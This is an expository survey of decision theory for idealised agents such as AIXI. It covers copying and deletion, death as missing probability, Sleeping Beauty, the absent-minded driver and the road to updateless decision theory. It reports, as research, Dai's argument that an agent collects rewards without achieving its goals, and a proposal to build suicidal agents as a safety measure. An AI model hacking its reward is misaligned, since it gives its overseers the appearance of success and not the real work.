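AIXI's formula computes a policy's value from the single history that the policy produces with each program in the prior. If the environment copies the agent, two percepts follow the same history, one for each copy, but the formula allows only one. If the environment deletes the agent, no percept follows. An agent may know exactly what will happen to every copy and still be unable to choose, because it doesn't know whose rewards to count.

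### Agents in slots

Orseau (2014), in *The Multi-slot Framework*, extended the interaction loop to cover copying and deletion. Each agent is a program in a numbered slot, which one can think of as a computer or a robot body. A step has three stages:

1. Every agent sends the environment an action.
2. The environment copies agents between slots. It may put an agent into several slots, including the one the agent came from, but never puts two agents into one slot. A slot that receives nothing ends up empty, even if it held an agent before.
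3. The environment sends a percept to every agent that now exists.

The agents don't see their slot numbers or how many copies there are. Orseau also excludes interaction, so there are no games between copies. What happens to an agent depends only on its own history and the slots involved.

Orseau lists nine possible definitions of an agent's future, some of them deliberately odd. The agent could count the percepts of all its copies, of only the first copy, or of the copies that get the least reward. It could also count every agent with the same history, whether or not they share an ancestor, or, at each step t, the agent in the t-th prime-numbered slot. None of these is obviously the right translation of AIXI's formula. Orseau develops three agents in detail.

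The copy-centred agent counts the percepts of all its copies and divides weight equally among them at each step. If it gave every copy full weight, values could become infinite. For example, if the number of copies doubled at each step and the agent discounted rewards by a factor of 0.9, the total weight would grow by a factor of 1.8 per step. Orseau acknowledges that the equal division is arbitrary.

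The static slot-centred agent counts only the percepts that arrive in one fixed slot. The dynamic slot-centred agent counts those that arrive in the slot it occupies now, so it has to estimate which slot that is. In a known deterministic environment where k agents share its history, it gives each of their slots a probability of 1/k.

This uncertainty complicates planning. If the environment copies an agent from slot 1 into slots 1 and 2 and shows both copies the same percept, each copy will act for the benefit of both slots, because it could be in either. Before the copying, the agent cares only about slot 1, so it has to plan around a successor whose goals differ from its own.

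### Two ways to teleport

The companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, describes experiments in which these agents choose between staying where they are for a reward of R′ and teleporting for a reward of R. In the first experiment, the environment moves the agent to the next slot and leaves nothing behind. The copy-centred agent moves whenever R is greater than R′. The slot-centred agents stay as long as R′ is positive, because they value everything after a move at zero.

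In the second experiment, the environment first copies the agent into the next slot. The new copy gets R, while the agent in the old slot gets 0 and disappears one step later. The slot-centred agents refuse again. For the copy-centred agent, let γ be the discount factor and V the value of always copying:

never copying: R′ + γR′ + γ²R′ + … = R′ / (1 − γ)

always copying: V = ½ · (R + γV) + ½ · 0, so V = R / (2 − γ)

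The agent therefore copies itself exactly when

R > R′ · (2 − γ) / (1 − γ)

When γ is 0.9, R must be more than 11 times R′, and when γ is 0.99, it must be more than 101 times R′. Yet the two experiments leave the same agent in the same slot with the same reward and differ only in the short life of the other copy.

The agent requires a high reward to accept copying because it divides its concern equally between the two copies. Giving the doomed copy half its concern makes it evaluate the procedure as if a coin toss decided whether it survived. If it gave both copies full weight, always copying would be worth R / (1 − γ), and it would accept whenever R was greater than R′, as in the first experiment. Full weights cause no infinities here, because only one copy survives each round. The theorem therefore reflects how much Orseau's agent cares about the doomed copy, and can't show that this amount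 is right.

AIXI has no concept of slots, but Orseau could still work out its behaviour because AIXI would build up its history in the same way. With a long enough history, AIXI picks whichever action gives more reward in either experiment, even if the difference is tiny. In every round of the second experiment, one copy gets 0 instead of R and has a single action left. Only copies that received R survive to face the choice again, so copying looks harmless from AIXI's history, and Orseau remarks that AIXI "never expects to be deleted".

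Orseau also tested learning agents whose hypotheses all described this kind of copying but disagreed about the slot numbers. The copy-centred learner behaved as if it knew the true environment. Suppose that R and R′ are equal and that the static slot-centred learner is forced to follow a fixed policy for a long time. It will then keep following that policy forever, whether it has always teleported or never has. This is because it disregards every hypothesis under which it would already have left its slot, and under some of the remaining hypotheses any departure from the policy would move it out of its slot, which it values at zero.

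### Death as missing probability

AIXI's prior already allows for deletion, because it includes programs that stop producing output, which no algorithm can reliably filter out. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the resulting shortfall in the percept probabilities as the probability that the agent dies:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

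Here h is the history, a the action and ν the environment. A policy needs a new percept before it can choose another action, so an agent that receives none never acts again. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a policy's own probabilities can also sum to less than one, so the agent can die by failing to act.

Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The reward is 0 because a missing percept adds nothing to the sum. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't affect an agent's choices, but here it can, because the reward for death stays at 0. If all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment will take any action that is certain to kill it at once. If no rewards are negative, it will avoid such actions as long as some alternative has a positive value.

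Smaller shifts can change how much risk the agent accepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "perilous" environment in which a safe action pays 1 and a risky action pays 2, but the risky action has an even chance of ending everything before it pays. Rewards count for a half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. With a constant c added to every reward, the values are

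always safe: 1 + c

always risky: (2 + c) / 3

When c is 0, the safe policy is better because it is worth 1 and the risky one is worth 2/3. If a designer subtracts 0.75 from every reward (c = −0.75), both rewards are still positive, but the safe policy is now worth 0.25 and the risky one about 0.42. The risky policy becomes better when c falls below −0.5.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death. A program that falls silent may just have failed to predict what comes next. They suggest treating the missing probability as total ignorance, so that the agent considers every way of distributing it over possible futures and plans for the worst. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future is zero reward forever, and the values are the same as before. In the perilous environment, the lowest reward is 1, so the risky policy is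 now worth 4/3 and beats the safe one. Under this rule, adding a constant to all rewards raises every policy's value equally, so it can't affect the choice. That removes the oddity, but if the silence is death, the agent is risking its life because it assumes that rewards will continue. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify planning for the worst.

AIXI grows more confident of its survival the longer it lives. Suppose two programs differ only in that one kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step. Every step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous program by 0.9, so if the odds start out even, the safe program is about ten times as likely after 22 steps. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the path it actually follows, goes to zero even if the danger is real. No observation could reverse this trend, because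 the agent observes nothing once it has died.

For a single agent, this inference is sound. If the starting odds were right, an agent that survives 22 steps is ten times as likely to be in the safe environment. Copying makes the inference doubtful, because in Orseau's second experiment one copy is certain to survive each round and have a reassuring record. AIXI also does not conclude that it is immortal. If one action is safe and another means jumping off a cliff, an AIXI that never jumps learns nothing about jumping and may keep believing that it would be fatal.

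Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using negative rewards as a safety measure. An agent that preferred death would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of making itself more intelligent. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

### The cost of locating an observer

Orseau had to choose the weights of the copies by hand. A universal prior could supply them instead, since a program that generates an agent's percepts has to determine where in the world the agent is. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, separates the two tasks. A program q generates the universe, and a program s extracts one observer's experience from it. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen, Hutter selects the one with the smallest

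Length(q) + Length(s)

If s did not count, the best theory would be worthless. A very short program can write out the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary. Its output contains every finite string of bits, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. But specifying where the record begins takes about as many bits as the record itself.

Orseau's framework allows an environment with the same defect. At every step, it copies each agent, then shows 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. After t steps there are 2ᵗ agents, and for any deterministic environment with these two observations, exactly one agent has a history that fits that environment. For example, one agent's history might look like a series of chess games. But specifying that agent's slot takes t bits, as many as writing out its observations.

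In an ordinary universe, specifying an observer's location takes few bits compared with specifying the laws of physics. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 bits pick out one person among seven billion, for a total of 111 bits. Hutter guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest might be only a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. On those figures, the observer's location adds less than 1 per cent to the length of the shortest program.

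A proposal called UDASSA turns program lengths into probabilities. It began on the everything-list, an email list about the idea that all possible universes exist, where Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, suggested weighting moments of experience by the universal prior. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, named the combination for the "universal distribution" and the "absolute self-selection assumption". An observer-moment is a snapshot of someone's conscious experience, encoded as a string of bits. Its weight is the probability that a universal machine outputs that string when it runs a random program. Under the self-selection assumption, people should reason as if their present moment had been drawn at random with these weights. In his *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney expects most of an observer's weight to come from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects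 the observer. These programs can be much shorter than one that spells out the observer's mind directly.

In the laboratory example, the original agent is in Room 1 and its copy is in Room 2. Suppose the program for the world is 16,000 bits long and it takes another 120 bits to locate either agent. Each then has a weight of 2^(−16,120), and the agent should give each room a probability of one half, because the 16,000 bits cancel out. Now suppose Room 1 is near an easily described landmark, so that locating the agent there takes 120 bits but locating the one in Room 2 takes 123. The original then has eight times the copy's weight, and the agent should give a probability of 8/9 to being the original. If the laboratory made ninety-nine copies, at 123 bits each, they would together have about 12.4 times the original's weight, and the agent should be 93 per cent confident that it was a copy.

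*UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, objects that distance from a landmark should not make one person count for more than another. How much a person counts would even change as they walked around, although they would not feel more or less real. The description lengths also depend on which universal machine is used, and Finney could only hope that one machine would eventually turn out to be the natural choice.

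UDASSA also doesn't determine what an agent about to be copied will experience next, because it weights separate moments without linking them into lives. AIXI's programs do generate whole histories, but each program has to follow one copy at every split. AIXI's expectation therefore depends on how many bits it takes to specify which copy to follow.

### Observers in a branching universe

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits at every quantum event, and every outcome happens in some branch. A program for such a universe may be short, but finding an observer in it also requires specifying a branch. After 1,000 two-way splits, that takes 1,000 bits, which divides the observer's weight by 2^1000. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), Finney credits this objection to Dai and concludes that each observer in such a universe has essentially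 no weight.

Finney offers two replies but finds neither very attractive. One is that the same people may exist in most branches, which would make them easier to find. The other is that our weight comes mostly from universes with a single history, where a short program generates events that only look random. If the program and its starting value, or seed, together take 300 bits, an observer there has 2^700 times the weight of one in the branching universe. Every apparently random event since the big bang would then follow from the seed. Finney also knew of no fully coherent interpretation of quantum mechanics other than many-worlds.

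Hutter's treatment of noise suggests a better reply. A theory that gives the observations a probability P needs a further |log₂ P| bits to specify what happened. A universe with one truly random history therefore needs 1,000 bits for 1,000 events with even odds, the same as the branching universe. Only a pseudo-random history can take fewer bits, but 300 bits can encode at most 2^300 of the 2^1000 possible records, so nearly all possible observers have records that no such generator produces.

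The objection also leaves out the number of branches. There are 2^1000 of them, each with 2^(−1000) of the program's weight, so together they keep all of it. A random draw can easily land in the branching universe, even though it is very unlikely to pick any particular observer there.

### Ninety duplicates and a die

Dai later abandoned UDASSA. In *against UD+ASSA*, Dai (2007) imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded a prisoner's mind into a computer. The scientist rolls a fair ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 duplicates of the prisoner. The prisoner must then guess whether the die landed on 0, and a correct guess wins financial support for the prisoner's family. All the copies run the same deterministic program, so they all give the same answer.

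The ten possible rolls contain 100 prisoners, 91 of them where the die landed on 0. If every copy counts equally, the prisoner should be 91 per cent confident of a 0. But answering "not 0" wins in nine rolls out of ten, and the family gets the same support however many copies give the answer. Dai would say "not 0", and argues that the weight of the outcomes one cares about matters, rather than one's own weight as an observer.

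One reader replied that the universal prior doesn't give 91 per cent, because picking out one of the 90 clones takes about 6.5 extra bits, which would leave the probability of a 0 at 10 per cent. That is correct if the locating program numbers the copies. If it gives an address in a computer memory of fixed size, each new copy adds another address of the same length, so the weight grows with the number of copies. Finney held that copies count in this way. "Not 0" is the better answer for Dai's prisoner under either encoding.

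## How should an agent choose when it cannot tell which moment or copy it is?

Dai's prisoner could choose well without working out how likely it was to be a duplicate, because the number of copies didn't affect the payoff. When payoffs do depend on the number of copies or awakenings, an agent needs a method for forming beliefs about which copy or moment it is and a method for acting on those beliefs. Whether a choice is right can depend on which two methods are combined.

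### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) describes an experiment in which researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

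Elga's answer is 1/3. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads. His main argument concerns a single run, in which Beauty could be in one of three situations: Monday after heads (H1), Monday after tails (T1) or Tuesday after tails (T2).

1. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so P(T1) = P(T2).
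2. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could toss the coin after that waking. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should give a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. So P(H1) = P(T1).
3. The three probabilities are equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty has learned nothing relevant to the coin. She already knew on Sunday, when her confidence in heads was 1/2, that she would wake at least once, so her confidence should stay at 1/2. Lewis accepted Elga's first step and gave T1 and T2 a probability of 1/4 each. Oddly, if Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she can rule out T2, and her confidence in heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, even if the toss is still to come.

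Elga's answer is odd in a different way. On Sunday, Beauty doesn't adopt a confidence of 1/3 in heads, even though she is certain she will have it on Monday without learning anything new about which world she is in. Elga accepts this, arguing that when she wakes she begins to count her own position in time as relevant to the coin.

A third group, the double halfers, assign probability 1/2 to heads both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2007) defends a hybrid model of this kind and acknowledges that it appears to violate Bayes' rule.

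| View | Heads, on waking | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Elga (thirder) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis (halfer) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### Betting at every waking

Suppose that at each waking Beauty may buy a ticket for x dollars that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She cannot tell the wakings apart, so if she buys once, she buys every time. The average gain per experiment is

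½ · (−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

and she should buy at any price below 2/3 of a dollar. Now suppose the researchers honour Monday's ticket but refund Tuesday's. The average gain is then

½ · (−x) + ½ · (1 − x) = ½ − x

and she should pay no more than half a dollar. The coin and Beauty's evidence are the same in both cases, so a fair price does not by itself reveal a correct credence. A thirder can get both prices right. In the second case she knows that her ticket is void in one of the three situations, and the other two are equally likely.

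A halfer who judges each bet separately can lose money steadily. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) showed this in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, using a problem equivalent to Sleeping Beauty, three years before Elga's paper. At each waking, someone offers her a bet that wins $1.10 after heads and loses $1 after tails. The halfer values the bet at 5 cents and accepts. She gains $1.10 after heads, but after tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so her average loss is 45 cents. She could avoid this by noticing that, after tails, if she accepts once she will accept both times. But a causal decision theorist would say that her present choice controls only one of the two bets.

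### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, the agent's choices affect how many decisions it faces. A driver must leave a highway at the second exit to get home, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and a driver who passes both exits spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The driver can't tell the two exits apart or remember having passed one.

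Always exiting earns 0 and never exiting earns 1. A driver who can randomise does better. If p is the probability of continuing at each junction, the plan is worth

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, and it is worth 4/3.

At a junction the driver reconsiders. Under this plan he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three, so he gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose that he now chooses a new p for this junction and any later one. He expects

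3/5 · (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 · (p + 4(1 − p))

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, while keeping to the plan appears to be worth 1.6. The driver knew he would reach a junction and his preferences haven't changed, yet he wants to abandon his plan. If he continues with probability 1/3 at both junctions, he earns only 1 on average.

His calculation relies on a belief that does not fit his new policy. The figure of 3/5 is right only if he followed the old plan at any earlier junction, but he would have reconsidered there too. A driver who continues one time in three should believe with probability 3/4 that he is at the first junction, which would make him want to change p again. His belief and his re-planned policy are consistent only at p = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. So even a driver with consistent beliefs does worse than under the old plan if he re-plans by choosing for both junctions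 at once.

### Choosing only for the present junction

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that the driver determines his action only at the junction where he is, and must take his behaviour at the other as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction, and still gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first:

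exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. More generally, if he expects to continue with probability q at the other junction, and his beliefs match q, continuing is better than exiting by

(4 − 6q) / (1 + q)

He prefers to continue if q is below 2/3 and to exit if it is above 2/3, so the best plan, q = 2/3, is the only stable one.

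A driver who cannot randomise has no stable choice. If he always continues, he is equally likely to be at either junction, and exiting would be worth 2 instead of 1. If he always exits, he must be at the first junction, and continuing would be worth 4. In a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai counts this against Aumann and colleagues' approach, since always continuing is still the best plan without randomisation. Dai proposes instead that the driver recompute the advance plan at each junction and carry it out, as the updateless algorithm does.

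Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded either. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they imagine a program that computes the driver's choice at each junction and then offers to replace itself with another, which will continue with some fixed probability from then on, so this driver does control any later junction. If the new program continues with probability 1/3, accepting still appears to be worth 1.8 instead of 1.6. But that figure assumes that the driver refused the same offer at any earlier junction, where he would have had the same reason to accept it.

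They also ask why the driver should not treat his present choice as evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances. The challenge is fair, especially if the driver is a program that runs unchanged at both junctions. Aumann and colleagues' driver reasons causally, as a causal agent does in a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, but here causal reasoning supports the best plan.

### Universal agents whose memory can change

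Neither problem, as posed, can arise for AIXI. Its formula uses the whole history, which grows at every step, so no two of its decisions have the same history. At the second junction, AIXI would remember passing the first, so it would exit and earn 4. On a second waking, it would be certain that the coin had landed tails. No drug could make it forget, because its memory is outside the environment.

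Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, remove this protection by letting the environment write the agent's memory at every step. The agent chooses using only that memory. They prove that in some environments an agent needs truly random behaviour to do well.

In their example with two actions, the environment gives the agent the same memory before its second and third actions. It records the second action, and from the third onwards it gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the recorded one. If the agent repeats the recorded action, the environment gives 0 and restores the same memory. A deterministic agent always acts the same way with the same memory, so its reward is 0 forever, while an agent that tosses a coin averages 1/2. For |A| actions, choosing uniformly has an average reward of 1 − 1/|A|. The paper states 1/|A|, which is correct only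 for two actions. A pseudo-random generator that kept its seed in memory would not help, because it would restart from the same seed.

The driver gains from randomness for the same reason. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that an agent has no need to randomise if it can never be in the same state of information twice in one run. If it can, randomising is strictly better for some payoffs. AIXI is deterministic, so it is no longer guaranteed to be optimal once the environment can edit its memory.

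An agent could check for tampering by asking whether it would have taken the actions in its recorded history. Orseau and Ring show how an environment can get past this check by letting the history grow unaltered for a while, then cutting off the latest part and changing the last remaining observation. Even an agent with a trustworthy clock may not notice. Once a reward-maximising agent has stopped exploring, its behaviour can become predictable enough for the environment to switch repeatedly between two false but consistent histories. Orseau and Ring also argue, less rigorously, that an environment could fool a knowledge-seeking agent only finitely many times, because the agent's actions stay unpredictable.

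An agent that knows its memory may be false has to judge environments by its present memory m alone. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose giving each deterministic environment q a weight proportional to

w(q) · Σ γₜ, summed over every step t at which q produces m

Here w(q) is the prior weight and γₜ is a discount that keeps the sum finite. Because every occurrence of m counts, this is close to the thirder's rule. Suppose the two outcomes of Beauty's coin are equally weighted environments, and γₜ is 1 for the first waking and 0.9 for the second. The probability of heads is then 1/2.9, or about 0.34. Orseau and Ring also consider counting only the first occurrence, which would give the halfer's 1/2. They suspect that there is no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

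The frequency of m depends on the agent's own past choices, which depended on the same kind of judgement. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by averaging over all possible action sequences, as if the agent had acted at random. Without the discount, this would give the driver a probability of 2/3 of being at the first junction, whatever his policy. A causal driver with that belief would settle on continuing with probability 5/6, which has an expected value of 1.25, compared with 4/3 for the best plan. To agree with the best plan, his beliefs must reflect how often his actual policy takes him to each junction.

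### Which beliefs fit which decision theory?

Go back to the tickets that pay $1 after tails at each waking. The best advance plan is to buy at any price below 2/3 of a dollar. The most that each kind of agent would pay is

| | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Evidential | 4/5 | 2/3 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both bet correctly. An evidential agent takes buying one ticket as proof that she also buys the other, so she counts two tickets after tails. If she is also a thirder, she has already given tails extra probability for the second waking, so she counts that waking twice. She would then buy tickets at 75 cents each and lose an average of 12.5 cents per experiment.

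*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) describes a similar case. "Left" pays 5 after heads, and "Right" pays 2 at each waking after tails. In advance, Left is worth 2.5 and Right 2, but the evidential thirder values Left at 5/3 and Right at 8/3, and so chooses Right. A reader of Dai's post calculated that the same double counting leads the driver to continue with probability 0.53.

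In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer extended these pairings to decision problems in general, including those with more than two wakings and several kinds of observation. Generalised thirding gives each situation a credence proportional to the expected number of times the agent is in it. Generalised double halving rules out every course of events in which the agent never has its present observation, keeps the prior odds between the rest, and divides the probability of each among the moments with that observation. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023), the best advance plan is always stable for a causal agent that uses generalised thirding and for an evidential agent that uses generalised double halving.

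Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved this for the causal agent. It holds because thirding weights each moment by how often it occurs, so the causal gain from an action, averaged with those weights, is proportional to how fast the plan's value would rise if the agent took that action slightly more often everywhere. No such change can improve the best plan. In the driver's case, the plan's value, 4p − 3p², has slope 4 − 6p, which is the numerator of the causal gain calculated earlier.

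The converse is false, because a stable policy may be a bad one. Suppose an agent wakes twice, forgets the first waking and says "A" or "B" each time. It earns 2 for saying A twice, 1 for saying B twice and 0 for a mixture. A causal thirder who expects to say B at the other waking will say B now, so always saying B is stable even though always saying A earns more. Saying A with probability 1/3 is also stable, although it earns only 2/3 on average and is the worst policy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, found the same problem in a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, where one of the causal thirder's three stable policies gives the lowest possible payoff.

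The evidential double halfer says A both times, because she chooses for every moment at which she has the same observation. But if she first wakes in a red room and then in a green one, her choice in one room no longer applies in the other, and saying B in both becomes stable for her too.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best advance plan is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP. Finding a stable policy for the evidential double halfer is also NP-hard. Finding one for the causal thirder appears to be easier. Gradually improving a policy can do it, though the resulting stable policy may be poor.

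The causal pairing also applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by simulation. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes one box. After heads, it fills the box at random, so overall its forecasts are right 75 per cent of the time. A thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4. With the usual million-dollar prize, both take one box even if they reason causally.

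The causal thirder and the causal halfer choose differently when the prize is smaller. If the opaque box can hold only $2,500, one-boxing is worth $1,875 in advance and two-boxing $1,625. The causal thirder expects to gain 1/3 × $2,500, or about $833, by taking one box, and to lose 2/3 × $1,000, or about $667, so she takes one. The causal halfer expects to gain $625 and lose $750, so she takes both. Cooper and colleagues extend the method to other predictors whose forecasts vary smoothly with the agent's policy. They also show that if forecasts can change abruptly, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief always makes the best advance plan stable for a causal agent.

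### Anthropic decision theory

If two different beliefs can lead to the same good choice, an agent might not need either. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong proposed anthropic decision theory, in which the agent chooses without estimating how likely it is to be a particular copy. The agent identifies every decision linked to its own, such as those of its copies or of its other wakings. It then chooses as if it controlled all of them, and weights each possible world by its ordinary probability.

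For Beauty, heads and tails each keep a probability of 1/2, and after tails her decision applies to two tickets. If all the winnings are added together, her average gain at a price of x per ticket is 1 − 1.5x, so she pays up to 2/3 for each. For the driver, the decisions at the two junctions are linked, so he chooses the probability p of continuing that maximises 4p − 3p², which is 2/3.

With copies instead of wakings, the price people will pay depends on how they value one another's payoffs, even if they agree completely about the coin. Suppose the coin creates one person after heads and two after tails, and each is offered the same ticket. People who care about the total gain of everyone created will pay up to 2/3. People who care about the average gain will pay only up to 1/2, because when two people each gain 1 − x after tails, their average gain is still 1 − x.

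The procedure doesn't determine how confident Beauty should be in heads, so thirders and halfers can still disagree about that. It also needs a rule for deciding which decisions are linked, which is easy for exact copies but not for people who merely reason alike. Finally, a selfish agent in a world with two copies can't calculate its own gain without deciding which copy's gain counts, which is the question the procedure was meant to avoid.

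### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to the thirder's rule, also known as the self-indication assumption. In this thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe down to two, T1 and T2, which are equally plausible on the evidence. There are a trillion trillion observers under T1 and a trillion times as many under T2. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because T2 is already about a trillion times as likely as T1. Most people find this absurd, yet Elga's Beauty similarly favours tails because it produces twice as many wakings.

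Anthropic decision theory replaces the philosopher's claim with a choice about whether to run the experiment. Suppose the number of civilisations facing this choice is proportional to the number of observers. Each can run the experiment and lose 1 unit of utility, or skip it and act as if T2 were true, losing L units if T1 is true. T1 and T2 each keep a probability of 1/2.

If the philosopher cares about the average cost per civilisation, running the experiment costs 1 and skipping it costs L/2, so it is worth running whenever L is above 2. If the philosopher cares about the total cost, let n be the number of civilisations under T1:

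run: ½ · n + ½ · 10¹² · n

skip: ½ · n · L

The experiment is now worth running only if L is above 10¹² + 1. The second philosopher would nearly always skip it because of the number of civilisations affected, rather than out of confidence in T2. If T2 is true, running the experiment wastes resources in a trillion times as many civilisations as a mistake would harm if T1 is true.

This explains the philosopher's behaviour without the implausible claim about physics, but it leaves some of the discomfort. Suppose the experiment is free, gives the wrong answer one time in a million, and has just favoured T1. Under T2, about a millionth of the civilisations would see this misleading result, which is still about a million times as many as would see it under T1. A philosopher who cares about totals would therefore still act as if T2 were true, unless a mistake under T1 were about a million times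 as bad as a mistake under T2. Weighting observers by description length would remove the imbalance, because locating one observer among a trillion times as many takes about 40 more bits.

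## How did these problems lead to updateless decision theory and its relatives?

Anthropic decision theory closely resembles a more general procedure, updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai published in 2009. A UDT agent picks the output that is best according to its prior, without discarding the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Dai had criticised AIXI in 2002 and later listed AIXI's separation from the world among the problems that led him to UDT.

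### From AIXI to UDT

In *decision theory papers* (2002), posted on 17 April, Dai asked the everything-list who else was interested in decision theory for a reality in which all possible universes exist. He recommended two papers, one about agents that do not know all the logical consequences of what they know. A week later, Hutter offered the list his paper on AIXI and invited discussion.

Dai's reply, *Re: decision theory papers* (2002), came the next day. In Hutter's model the environment sends the rewards, so the environment's program has to include whatever the agent is supposed to achieve. Dai argued that if this program is less intelligent than the agent, the agent will find ways to collect rewards without achieving anything, much as drug abusers do. Assuming that the environment is intelligent enough would only move the problem elsewhere.

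Dai wanted to put the evaluation inside the agent and define its goals in terms of the environment's internal state. Otherwise, he wrote, one cannot explain why people care about things they will never see, such as events after their death. He expected this to be very difficult, because there was little theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs.

The algorithm in Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) has goals of this kind, but the article doesn't mention AIXI. Dai presents his theory as a synthesis of ideas from the online forum LessWrong and some of his own. He says he wrote it up because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, seemed unlikely to publish his "timeless decision theory" soon.

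Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) is the best evidence that AIXI mattered to the theory's development. One entry is how to design an agent similar to AIXI whose goals concern the outside world and not only what it observes. Others include Sleeping Beauty, Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist. Dai adds in a comment that the list's first link is to a 1997 post, from a time when he had no interest in AI but was wondering how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied.

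By Dai's own account three years after the event, AIXI was one of about ten motives. Hutter's message cannot have started the project, since Dai had already been thinking about copied minds for five years and had raised decision theory on the list a week earlier. The 2002 exchange plausibly shaped the form of the 2009 algorithm, which does what Dai asked for in his reply, but he does not say so. His 2007 argument about the prisoner and the ten-sided die looks like another step toward that algorithm, because in it he already weighted outcomes instead of observers.

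### The 2009 algorithm

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm knows its own source code S and receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output Y.

The algorithm treats the world as a program that may call S. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S on X receives Y. The choice also affects programs that contain no copy of S but run something logically equivalent, such as a differently written program that always gives the same output, and even programs that compute only the first bit of S's output.

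The agent usually does not know which program describes its universe, so its designers give it a list of programs P₁, P₂ and so on. Let E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩ be a list of complete execution histories, one for each program, and let U(E) be the utility of that list. For each possible output Y, a component that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition" gives the probability P_Y(E) that the programs would run in this way if S returned Y. The agent then returns

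Y* = argmax(Y) Σ P_Y(E) · U(E), summed over every list of histories E

In the simplest case, the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another. The utility is then a weighted sum over programs, and the weights work like a prior. Dai did not specify how the mathematical intuition works. He regarded as open problems both how an agent with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical facts and how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. He suggested that the list should by default cover every mathematical structure, in case they all exist.

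Newcomb's problem is easy to write as such a program. The program calls S once to make the forecast, fills the opaque box if the result is "one box", and calls S again with the same input to get the agent's choice. Both calls return the same answer, so the payout is $1,000,000 if S returns "one box" and $1,000 if it returns "both boxes". AIXI's programs can include only the first call, because they take the agent's actual choice as an input.

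### Why the agent can do without updating

The algorithm never sets a program's probability to zero or rescales the others. If a program never calls S with input X, and nothing else in it depends on what S would return for X, it adds the same amount to the expected utility of every output. The agent can therefore ignore that program when comparing outputs.

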